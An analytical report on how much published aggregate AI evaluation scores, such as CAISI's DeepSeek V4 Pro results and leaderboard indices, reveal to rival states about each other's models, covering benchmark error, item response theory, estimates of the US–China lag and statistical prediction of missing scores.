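# What published aggregate AI evaluation scores reveal to rival states

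## What an aggregate score is and what a rival could learn from it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, the test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each answer right or wrong. The tasks range from answering multiple-choice science questions to fixing faults in real software. The tester reports the share of answers the model got right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, independent groups collect them in public rankings called leaderboards, and several governments now have testing bodies that publish their own.

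Foreign governments can read published scores. When two states compete over AI, as the United States and China do, a score also gives one state a little intelligence about the other's technology. How much it reveals depends on what else the tester publishes and how much the reader already knew.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a number

A single question or problem in a benchmark is a "test item" in the vocabulary of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testers from a group of government testing bodies. (The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union belong to the group. China does not.)

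The score depends on the harness as well as the test items. The harness is the software that feeds the tasks to the model, the tools the model may use, and the budget of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) after which the run stops. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that different harnesses produced scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

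A score also depends on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance, such as rewording the instructions or letting the model reason for longer. A tester who skips it may badly underestimate the model. The score therefore reflects the model, the harness and the tester's effort together, but a reader abroad often learns only the model's name.

Even with all that held fixed, a score carries chance error, because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions someone might have asked. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual estimate of this error, which is the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of items. If a model solves half of a set of pass-or-fail items, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so 100 items give an error of 5 points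 and 400 items an error of 2.5. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a particular set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The error applies to the latter, which is also what a rival cares about.

### From a yes or no to the whole exam

Testers can publish more or less detail about the same test. The table's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, come from an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government's AI testing body within NIST.

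| What the tester publishes | What the reader gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold statement | Whether a model has passed a named level | "The model has reached a critical capability level" |
| Headline score | One figure for the whole model | 800 on a combined scale, give or take 28 |
| Scores by domain | One figure per field or benchmark | 44% on moving software between programming languages, 97% on a mathematics contest |
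| Item-level results | Pass or fail on each task | Task 17 solved, task 18 failed |
| Transcripts | Everything the model wrote and did | Each command an agent typed, and the computer's reply |
| Test tasks | The questions, and perhaps the answers | The exam paper |

Headline scores and domain scores are aggregate scores because each reduces many items to one number. A threshold statement contains no number, but we can group it with them because it works much like an aggregate score rounded to yes or no. Developers may base it on expert judgement as well as tests. Some threshold statements never reach the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy for a model that reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Under that policy, the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities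 and decides what to tell them.

Item-level results show more than a model's overall strength. Two models can both score 60% but fail on quite different tasks, and the pattern of failures may point to a model's weaknesses or even its identity. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers need these records to check which items drive a score and whether the items measure what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

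Transcripts also reveal the tester's methods. The International Network tells testers to keep full logs because summary statistics are not enough to catch bugs or cheating, but testers can keep logs without sharing them with a rival, who could copy the elicitation techniques in them. Releasing the test tasks reveals nothing about any model, but it lets developers train on them, by accident or on purpose, which makes later scores too high. Some testers therefore hide the tasks and publish only the scores, as CAISI does with its software-porting test. NIST has also started a programme that scores models on data hidden from their developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

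### What a rival wants to know

A rival state may want to know how capable the other side's best model is. A score is fairly direct evidence of this because it records what one model did on a set of tasks, but it does not show whether the developer has a better model in house. A score also loses its value near the top of the scale. On the mathematics contest in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 look nearly equal, at 97% and 100%, but on the software-porting test they scored 44% and 78%.

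A rival can learn little from the published score of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters and a competent rival can run its own tests. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, this way on hardware it chose. A rival can learn more from the scores of closed models, and most from the scores of models that outsiders cannot use at all.

Computing power is harder to infer. Developers who use more of it in training have generally produced higher-scoring models, and a trained model usually does better when it can use more computation on each answer. The International Network says this second effect can be especially strong in advanced mathematics. A high score is therefore only weak evidence of large computing resources. Batzner and colleagues describe two agent programs, Codex and OpenClaw, that used the same underlying model, GPT-5.4,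 and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark at different cost. Published records rarely help, because only 3% of them, averaged over the 31 reporting formats in Batzner and colleagues' collection, give the number of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size.

A rival can also use aggregate scores to estimate the pace of progress, but it needs at least two dated scores on a common scale. CAISI compared dated results from many models in this way to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the American frontier by about eight months. A lag measured in months appeals to governments because it gives them a rough idea of how long an advantage might last.

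### How much one more score adds

Marginal information is what a reader learns from a score beyond what they already knew from the public record. One reader can learn a great deal from a published score while another learns very little from it.

Suppose a rival expects a model to score about 60 on some test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, which means roughly two chances in three that the true figure lies between 50 and 70. A result of 70 then appears, with an error of 5 points. To combine the two, statisticians work with precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation, and simply add:

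1/σ²(after) = 1/σ²(before) + 1/σ²(result)

Here the total precision is 1/100 + 1/25 = 0.05. The new variance is 1/0.05 = 20, so the standard deviation is about 4.5 points. The new result supplies 80% of the total precision, so the rival's best guess moves 80% of the way toward that result, from 60 to 68.

A rival that studies the leaderboards first might already have cut its uncertainty from 10 points to 4, with its best guess still at 60. Adding the same published result then gives 1/16 + 1/25 = 0.1025, so the uncertainty falls only to about 3.1 and the best guess moves by 4 points instead of 8. The result removes 0.9 points of uncertainty for this rival, compared with 5.5 for one that hadn't studied the leaderboards.

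The formula assumes that errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the new result is independent of what the rival knew before. Neither assumption holds very well. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 100, so the bell curve fails at the ends. The new result may not be independent because leaderboards and a new test may share tasks, a harness, or a developer who tuned the model for that style of question. If the errors correlate at 0.5, a rival who starts with an error of 4 points reduces it only to 3.8, and if they correlate at 0.8, the new result adds nothing.

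The rival also has to know how large the error is. The two figures for LLaMA 65B differ by 15 points, so a reader who does not know the harness might reasonably treat 15 as the error. The next table shows how an error of that size changes the example. In its last row, the tester has the usual error of 5 points but reveals only that the model passed a threshold, which happens to equal the rival's best guess.

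| What the rival sees | Uncertainty was 10 points | Uncertainty was 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| A score with an error of 5 points | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| A score with an error of 15 points | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Only that the score passed the line | 7.0 | 3.5 |

A rival can learn more from a statement that a model has passed a threshold than from a full score produced with an unknown harness. How much it learns depends largely on where the threshold is. It learns almost nothing if everyone assumed the model had passed that threshold long ago, but a great deal if the threshold is well above its best guess.

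### Turning many scores into one estimate

Leaderboards hold results from many different tests, and a rival has to boil them down somehow before doing any of this arithmetic. The standard tool is item response theory (IRT), which comes from the study of school exams. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) writes out its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, for language models. The probability that a model solves an item depends only on the model's ability θ minus the item's difficulty b:

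P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%.

Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so both have to be estimated together from the results. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes a simple routine that starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and computes the success rates they predict. It then raises a model's ability if the model did better than predicted, and lowers a benchmark's difficulty if models did better on it than predicted. It repeats this until the values stop changing, up to a limit of 2,000 times. CAISI's combined scale uses the same one-parameter statistical model.

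A rival could fit the model to published aggregate scores, without item-level results. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* did this with scores on nine benchmarks, treating each benchmark as one item. The estimated difficulties ranged from −1.70 for the easiest (MGSM, grade-school mathematics in several languages) to 1.71 for the hardest (SimpleBench), with SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, at 0.95. On those values, an AI model that scores 50% on SWE-bench should score about 93% on MGSM and 32% on SimpleBench. A rival who has seen the SWE-bench score can therefore predict the other two, and learns little more from them if they are close to the predictions.

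The one-parameter model also implies that, when all AI models attempt the same items, the total number solved contains everything the results can reveal about ability. If that were exactly true, a government that published the total but withheld the item-level results would hide the details of its model's weaknesses but reveal the whole estimate of its strength. Real items differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, and more elaborate versions of IRT allow for this, so the pattern of passes and failures does add some information about ability.

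The estimate is also narrower than the word "ability" suggests. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as performance within one benchmark domain and one way of running the test, and warns against reading it as general intelligence. It also notes that the number of models limits how precisely item difficulty can be estimated, and that there are often few models and a great many items.

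### Why governments have to decide

A government can settle these matters alone when it publishes its own test results, but not when it exchanges results with a rival. Such exchanges have been proposed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers evaluation as one possible area for cooperation and finds it harder than agreeing on common protocols. In an exchange, someone has to decide which results are safe to share.

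Existing advice on disclosure mostly treats aggregate scores as safe to share. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) puts aggregate results in the fully public category, the most open of four, and lets researchers restrict prompts and evaluation traces to vetted colleagues. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise favoured sharing general insights widely and details only with trusted technical bodies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) expects companies that put security first to give even their outside testers only high-level information about internal evaluations. But this advice is chiefly about misuse and trade secrets. A rival state may want the aggregate score itself, to estimate how capable a country's best model is.

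The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues mention in connection with verification, is a loose precedent from arms control. It let states fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution the parties had fixed beforehand. For test results, the equivalent of setting the resolution would be deciding how many domains to report separately, how coarsely to round the scores, and whether to name the model.

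## What leaderboards and government tests already publish

A foreign analyst with a web browser and paid accounts at the main AI companies can already learn a good deal about American and Chinese models. Several organisations test most notable models soon after release and publish the scores with each model named. A new score from a government would add to this public record.

### The public leaderboards

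Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For most models, its May 2026 table gives the exact version, the developer and its country, the release date, and a score with an error range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 (error range 155.4 to 165.8). Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released three days before GPT-5.5, scores 151.6 (148.4 to 159.3). The table also lists a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, so Epoch apparently gets access to some models before the public does.

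Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models, publishes a similar Intelligence Index. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, from the American developer Anthropic, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Five months earlier, *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) had reported a score of 51 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Artificial Analysis changed its method between those dates, so the lower score in November doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese models got worse. An analyst comparing models has to take all the scores from one edition of the index.

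LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, relies on people's votes instead of an answer key, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then estimates each model's strength from all the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Rasch formula with an opponent's strength in place of a task's difficulty. Votes come in quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of the site's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

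The ARC Prize Foundation sets abstract puzzles for AI models and keeps some of the puzzles private. Its published scores may not be directly comparable with other testers' scores, because testers don't all combine results in the same way. CAISI, for example, used the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but took a plain average over tasks, which differs from the official method.

Developers also publish their own test results, often in a "system card", a document that describes a new model and its risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards include findings from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, but none from CAISI.

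Governments can publish test results almost as quickly as leaderboards do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot launched the model, before anyone could download it.

| Publisher | What the analyst gets for a named model | How soon after release |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Developer, country, release date, score with error range, sometimes an estimate of training compute | Sometimes tested before release |
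| Artificial Analysis | One combined score | Days |
| LMArena | Score from users' votes, with error range | Hours |
| CAISI | Scores by benchmark, a combined score, cost per solved task | A week for Kimi K3 |
| UK AISI | Scores on cyber tasks, cost per run | Weeks to months |
| Developers | The scores they choose to report | Usually at release |

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed government scores come from tests of Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the largest gap in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI has also published results for Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2.

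The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in May 2026. CAISI ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends and gave all the models the same agent software and token budgets. To rule out a faulty set-up, it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. The evaluation used nine benchmarks across five domains. Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, are held out, meaning the public cannot see the tasks.

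| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
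| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | none | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI computes the combined score with the one-parameter model described earlier, and gives each of the five domains equal weight. On its scale, 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are higher by a factor of

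3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1. GPT-5.5 then has odds of 12.5 and solves the task about 93% of the time (12.5 out of 13.5). Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, would solve it about 75% of the time. In the later report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI define the scale slightly differently, as a factor of ten for every 400 points. That raises GPT-5.5's odds to about 14 but hardly changes its 93% success rate.

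The percentages in the table look much closer together than a factor of 12.5 suggests. On ARC-AGI-2, 79% and 46% correspond to odds of about 3.8 and 0.85, a ratio of only 4.4. This is partly because the combined scale describes one task of a given difficulty. A whole benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that both nearly always fail, which narrow the gap between their scores. An analyst who applied the factor of 12.5 to a whole benchmark would overrate the American lead.

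CAISI converted the score into a time lag by finding the American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro in capability. That was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The table shows how both answers could come from honest testing. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 33 to 39 percentage points on three benchmarks (the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2) and by at most 7 points on the other six. On four of those six, DeepSeek V4 Pro even beats Opus 4.6. A tester who had only the six would probably have agreed with DeepSeek. But under CAISI's weighting the three benchmarks with large gaps carry half the total weight, since the cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 each make up a whole domain. (One of those results is also partly an estimate. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only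 some of the cyber tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.)

The choice of benchmarks affects the estimated lag far more than chance error does. CAISI puts the 95% error range for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 28 points either way. If GPT-5 is near 800 on the scale, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is about two weeks of progress, whereas the two estimates of the lag differ by six months.

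### Why the estimates of the lag disagree

Other testers get different numbers. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026), published in July, put the lag at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Some of the disagreement remains even when testers evaluate the same model.

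| Basis of the estimate | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figures | About 2 months | |
| Artificial Analysis index | | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, five domains | About 8 months | |

Much of this comes from the choice of tests. Each short cyber task tests a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. In the long simulated attack, the model must complete up to 32 steps on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Chinese models do worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has few such tests and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

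Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also shows a lag that varies by test. It lists four months on the general index, about seven months on a test of reading photographs of half-built furniture, and six to seven months on cyber tasks, for which Epoch tested the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026. A general index can therefore understate the lag in a field that matters to a military planner.

The measured lag also tends to be longer on held-out tasks, because developers are less likely to have trained on them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four-month lag gives CAISI's eight months, although the match could well be a coincidence.

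The testers also compare different groups of models. CAISI compares American with Chinese models, while Epoch and UK AISI compare closed with open-weight ones. The two groupings overlap heavily but not completely. Epoch's table includes Qwen3-Max, a closed Chinese model from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight American model from OpenAI. If a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, an estimate of how far open-weight models lag will not include it.

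A lag can be computed in several ways. yaroslavvb measures the time from when any closed model first reached a score to when an open model with the same score came out. By this measure, Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, was at least five months behind, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. CAISI draws trend lines through each country's best models, which smooths out the jumps, and Epoch averages over several months. None of these methods predicts how long the weaker side will need to catch up. GLM-5.2 reached 51 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4, but by then the best closed model was already at 60.

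Some reports express the gap as a percentage instead, which can make it look much smaller or larger. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later Ahmed gave Artificial Analysis scores of 65 and 47, which are 28 percent apart, and his headline put the possible lag at up to nine months. A percentage means little unless the reader knows which test it comes from and where the scale starts.

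The estimates at least agree on which country is ahead. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. A rival state can therefore learn from the public record that American models lead, and can estimate that lead at between a few months and most of a year.

### Can outsiders check the private tests?

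CAISI's estimate rests partly on tests that outsiders cannot repeat, including PortBench, so readers in Beijing or Brussels have to take those scores on trust. CAISI also has an obvious interest in the result. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and when it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's estimate of a widening gap with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

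CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. That would rule out running many tests and keeping only those on which DeepSeek did badly, but not choosing a set that favoured American models from the start, for instance because CAISI already knew which kinds of task Chinese models did poorly on. Outsiders also have only CAISI's word for the commitment. CAISI could have made it verifiable by publishing a list of the benchmarks, or a cryptographic fingerprint of the private tasks, before testing began.

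Some indirect evidence supports CAISI's result. Anyone can rerun the public benchmarks in its table. UK AISI, using different private tests, also found DeepSeek V4 Pro well behind on long cyber tasks, although as an ally's agency it is not fully independent. The finding on LessWrong that private tests show a larger gap does not depend on PortBench.

According to the same analysis, testers who want to keep their tasks secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a poor host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself. The evidence makes a lag longer than DeepSeek's figure of two months quite likely, but it doesn't establish a lag of eight months.

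### Developers choose which scores to show

DeepSeek's two-month figure came from benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, as developers normally do. A careful analyst will discount the figure for this, but it is harder to work out by how much, because outsiders rarely see the scores a developer left out.

Singh and colleagues studied two million LMArena votes on 243 models and found that LMArena let a few large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 unnamed versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

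Picking the best of several results inflates the score even when the versions are equally good. Each score reflects a version's true strength plus some luck, and the highest score tends to come from a version that was lucky. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard.

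By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points above the true value on average, from luck alone. The error margins on the two scores were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% ranges, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 scores would average about two standard deviations above the truth. Versions that differ in quality would add to this gain. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper also reports a simulation of the gain, but its figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

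Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on other tasks improved little, so a developer with plenty of this data could climb the leaderboard without making its model much better at anything else.

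Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena, and they disclose this. Their experiment with the identical copies is still hard to dismiss.

Selective publication distorts a foreign analyst's comparison of two countries only if one side does more of it. Meta, Google and Amazon, all American, did the most private testing in early 2025, so LMArena may have overstated the American lead at that time. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made that lead look smaller.

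Governments also choose what to publish. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, and has published reports on only some of them. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. CAISI still published its Kimi K3 assessment in July. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had reportedly been unable to publish its assessments and why it no longer reported on propaganda in Chinese models. Three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, are also jointly setting up a classified benchmarking process, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute.

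### What a government adds by testing a model on sale

If a model is on sale and the benchmark is public, a government's score adds very little to what a rival state could learn by testing the model itself. CAISI reports that GPT-5.5 scores 96% on GPQA-Diamond, and a rival with an account could run the same questions. Even long tests are cheap for a state. One attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. The official score saves the rival a little work and gives it a result to check its own tests against.

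A score on held-out tasks reveals somewhat more. China learns little about DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, from CAISI's report, but it learns how two American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, performed on software tasks that neither developer could have trained on. It could get a similar answer by writing its own private tasks and buying access to both models. DeepSeek's engineers also learn roughly how much worse their model performs on unfamiliar work, which is useful if they didn't already know.

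For the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers switched off the outer safeguards that block dangerous requests on the American models. The published scores therefore show a level of skill that a foreign customer could not easily measure. The versions on sale keep the safeguards on, so a rival who tries the same attacks through an ordinary account may be measuring refusals instead of skill. The leading American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, against 17 for Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, a public test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, they achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives their average score on that test as 76.2% and Kimi K3's as 32%.

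UK AISI and CAISI named the Chinese model in these comparisons but reported only an average score for the leading American models. A rival could therefore learn roughly what those American models can do with their safeguards off, but not directly which one did best or by how much.

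## Statistical studies of how much one more score adds

Many benchmark scores are easy to predict from others. Models that do well in mathematics contests, for example, also tend to do well at repairing software. If an analyst abroad could have predicted a score, publishing or withholding it makes little difference to what they know.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, measured the limits of such prediction. They work at Microsoft and wanted to save developers the cost of running dozens of tests on every new model. An intelligence analyst could use their method just as well, because it needs only published scores, not access to the model.

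Other researchers had already noticed the overlap. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation in scores. Ruan and colleagues (2024) computed a few such factors from standard benchmarks and used them to estimate how models would do on other tasks. Burnham (2025), at Epoch AI, split scores into general capability and a remainder that depended on the developer. The title of his post, "Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness", refers to Anthropic's Claude models.

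### Two numbers for each model

Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that the public table of scores is roughly "rank 2", meaning that two numbers per model, combined with two weights per test, nearly reproduce the whole table. In the invented example below, 0 stands for an average model and higher is better.

| Model | Overall strength | Lean towards coding | Coding test | Mathematics test | Science test |
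|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −2 | 1 | −1 | −3 | ? |

The coding score is strength plus lean, the mathematics score is strength minus lean, and the science score is strength alone. An analyst sees only the three test columns and must find the pattern in them. For models A and B, the science score is exactly halfway between the other two. If model C follows the same pattern, it will score −2 in science, and the analyst will learn nothing new if its developer publishes that score.

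In a rank-1 table, models would differ only in overall strength, so one known score for a model would determine all its others. In a rank-3 table, each model would have a third number, such as one for how much it leans towards science. Model C's science score could then be anything, and the analyst would have to wait for the result.

### Filling in the real table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered scores from release announcements, system cards, technical reports and leaderboards. By May 2026 they had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but scores for only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. That left 133 benchmarks and 84 models, with 52 of the models from American companies and 30 from Chinese ones. The 2,604 known scores cover 23.3% of the remaining pairs.

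To predict the rest, the method first converts each percentage score s with the logit function:

logit(s) = ln(s / (100 − s))

This is the logarithm of the odds of success, which stretches the scale at both ends. Going from 50% to 59% adds about 0.4, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4. The method then rescales each benchmark so that its known scores have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

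The next step is matrix completion, which means filling the gaps in a table from the pattern in its known cells. The prediction for a model starts from the model's average on the tests it has taken. The method then adds a correction made from two numbers for the model and two weights for the test, as in the invented table. To find them, a computer starts with random values, works out the model numbers that best fit the known scores, holds those fixed while it improves the test weights, and keeps alternating. A penalty on large values stops it from fitting noise. Reversing the earlier conversions then turns the results back into percentages. (Because the model's average counts too, each model really gets three numbers, so the method is a little more flexible than "rank 2" suggests.)

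Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors after hiding some known scores and predicting them with different numbers of factors. Two gave the smallest errors. They also found that two factors explained between 91% and 98% of the variation among models in blocks of the table with no missing scores. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the block with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five factors are always enough to describe the differences among six models.

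The first factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks count towards it in the same direction. The second separates coding and long documents from web search and contest mathematics. The tests at the coding end are mostly older, though, so this factor may partly reflect when people ran the tests.

Other tables of scores seem to need more factors. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) found that it takes eight factors to explain 90% of the variance in a table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards, although two are enough for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Smola also notes that too few models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate its correlations well. So "rank 2" may describe how much an analyst can recover from patchy public data, and the models themselves may differ in more ways.

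### How large the errors are

The median error is the miss that half of the predictions beat. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report it for several situations.

| What the analyst knows | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| Only the average score on the benchmark | About 10 |
| Some of the model's other scores | 4.6 |
| The model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks | 3.93 |
| One score of a newly released model | 9.20 |
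| Five scores of a newly released model | 4.83 |
| Ten scores of a newly released model | 2.57 |

The five well-chosen benchmarks are GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles and a rating from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The bottom three rows cover 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. The method used only older models to predict each one, as in a real forecast. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the basic test in August 2026 on a larger table of 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

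The last four figures in the table make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because they count each score that the analyst already knows as a prediction with no error. For example, xAI's Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores. When the analyst knows ten of them, those ten count as zeros, so the median of all 21 is the smallest of the eleven real errors, which the paper reports as 0.5 points. The effect is much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79 scores. Its median error is 7.0 points when the analyst knows five scores and 5.7 when the analyst knows ten. The five well-chosen benchmarks also had an advantage, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked them using the same table of scores on which they then tested them.

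I would therefore take 4.6 points as the fairest of these figures, since it counts only scores that the method had to predict.

Even that figure includes some noise. Two runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points, and changing the harness can move a score by more than 5. Part of each prediction error therefore comes from noise in the published score, not from the analyst's ignorance of the model.

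An analyst who knows the models by reputation may predict missing scores more accurately. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 a model's known scores and those of five similar models, and asked it to predict a missing one. Its median error was 4.7 points when they hid the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 when they showed them. GPT-5.5 may have recalled some of the published scores instead of predicting them, but a foreign analyst can look those up too.

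An analyst learns the most from a model's first few scores. With only one score, the analyst predicts the model's other scores little better than by guessing each benchmark's average. With five, the error is roughly half as large, even if the true error is somewhat higher than 4.83. A government that has published five general scores for a model has therefore also made it possible to estimate many of its other scores roughly.

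### What a median leaves out

The median error doesn't show how large the errors are in the worse half of the predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also compute 90% prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the true score nine times out of ten. These are about 27 points wide, so an analyst who predicts a score of 60% should allow for anything from about 46% to 74%.

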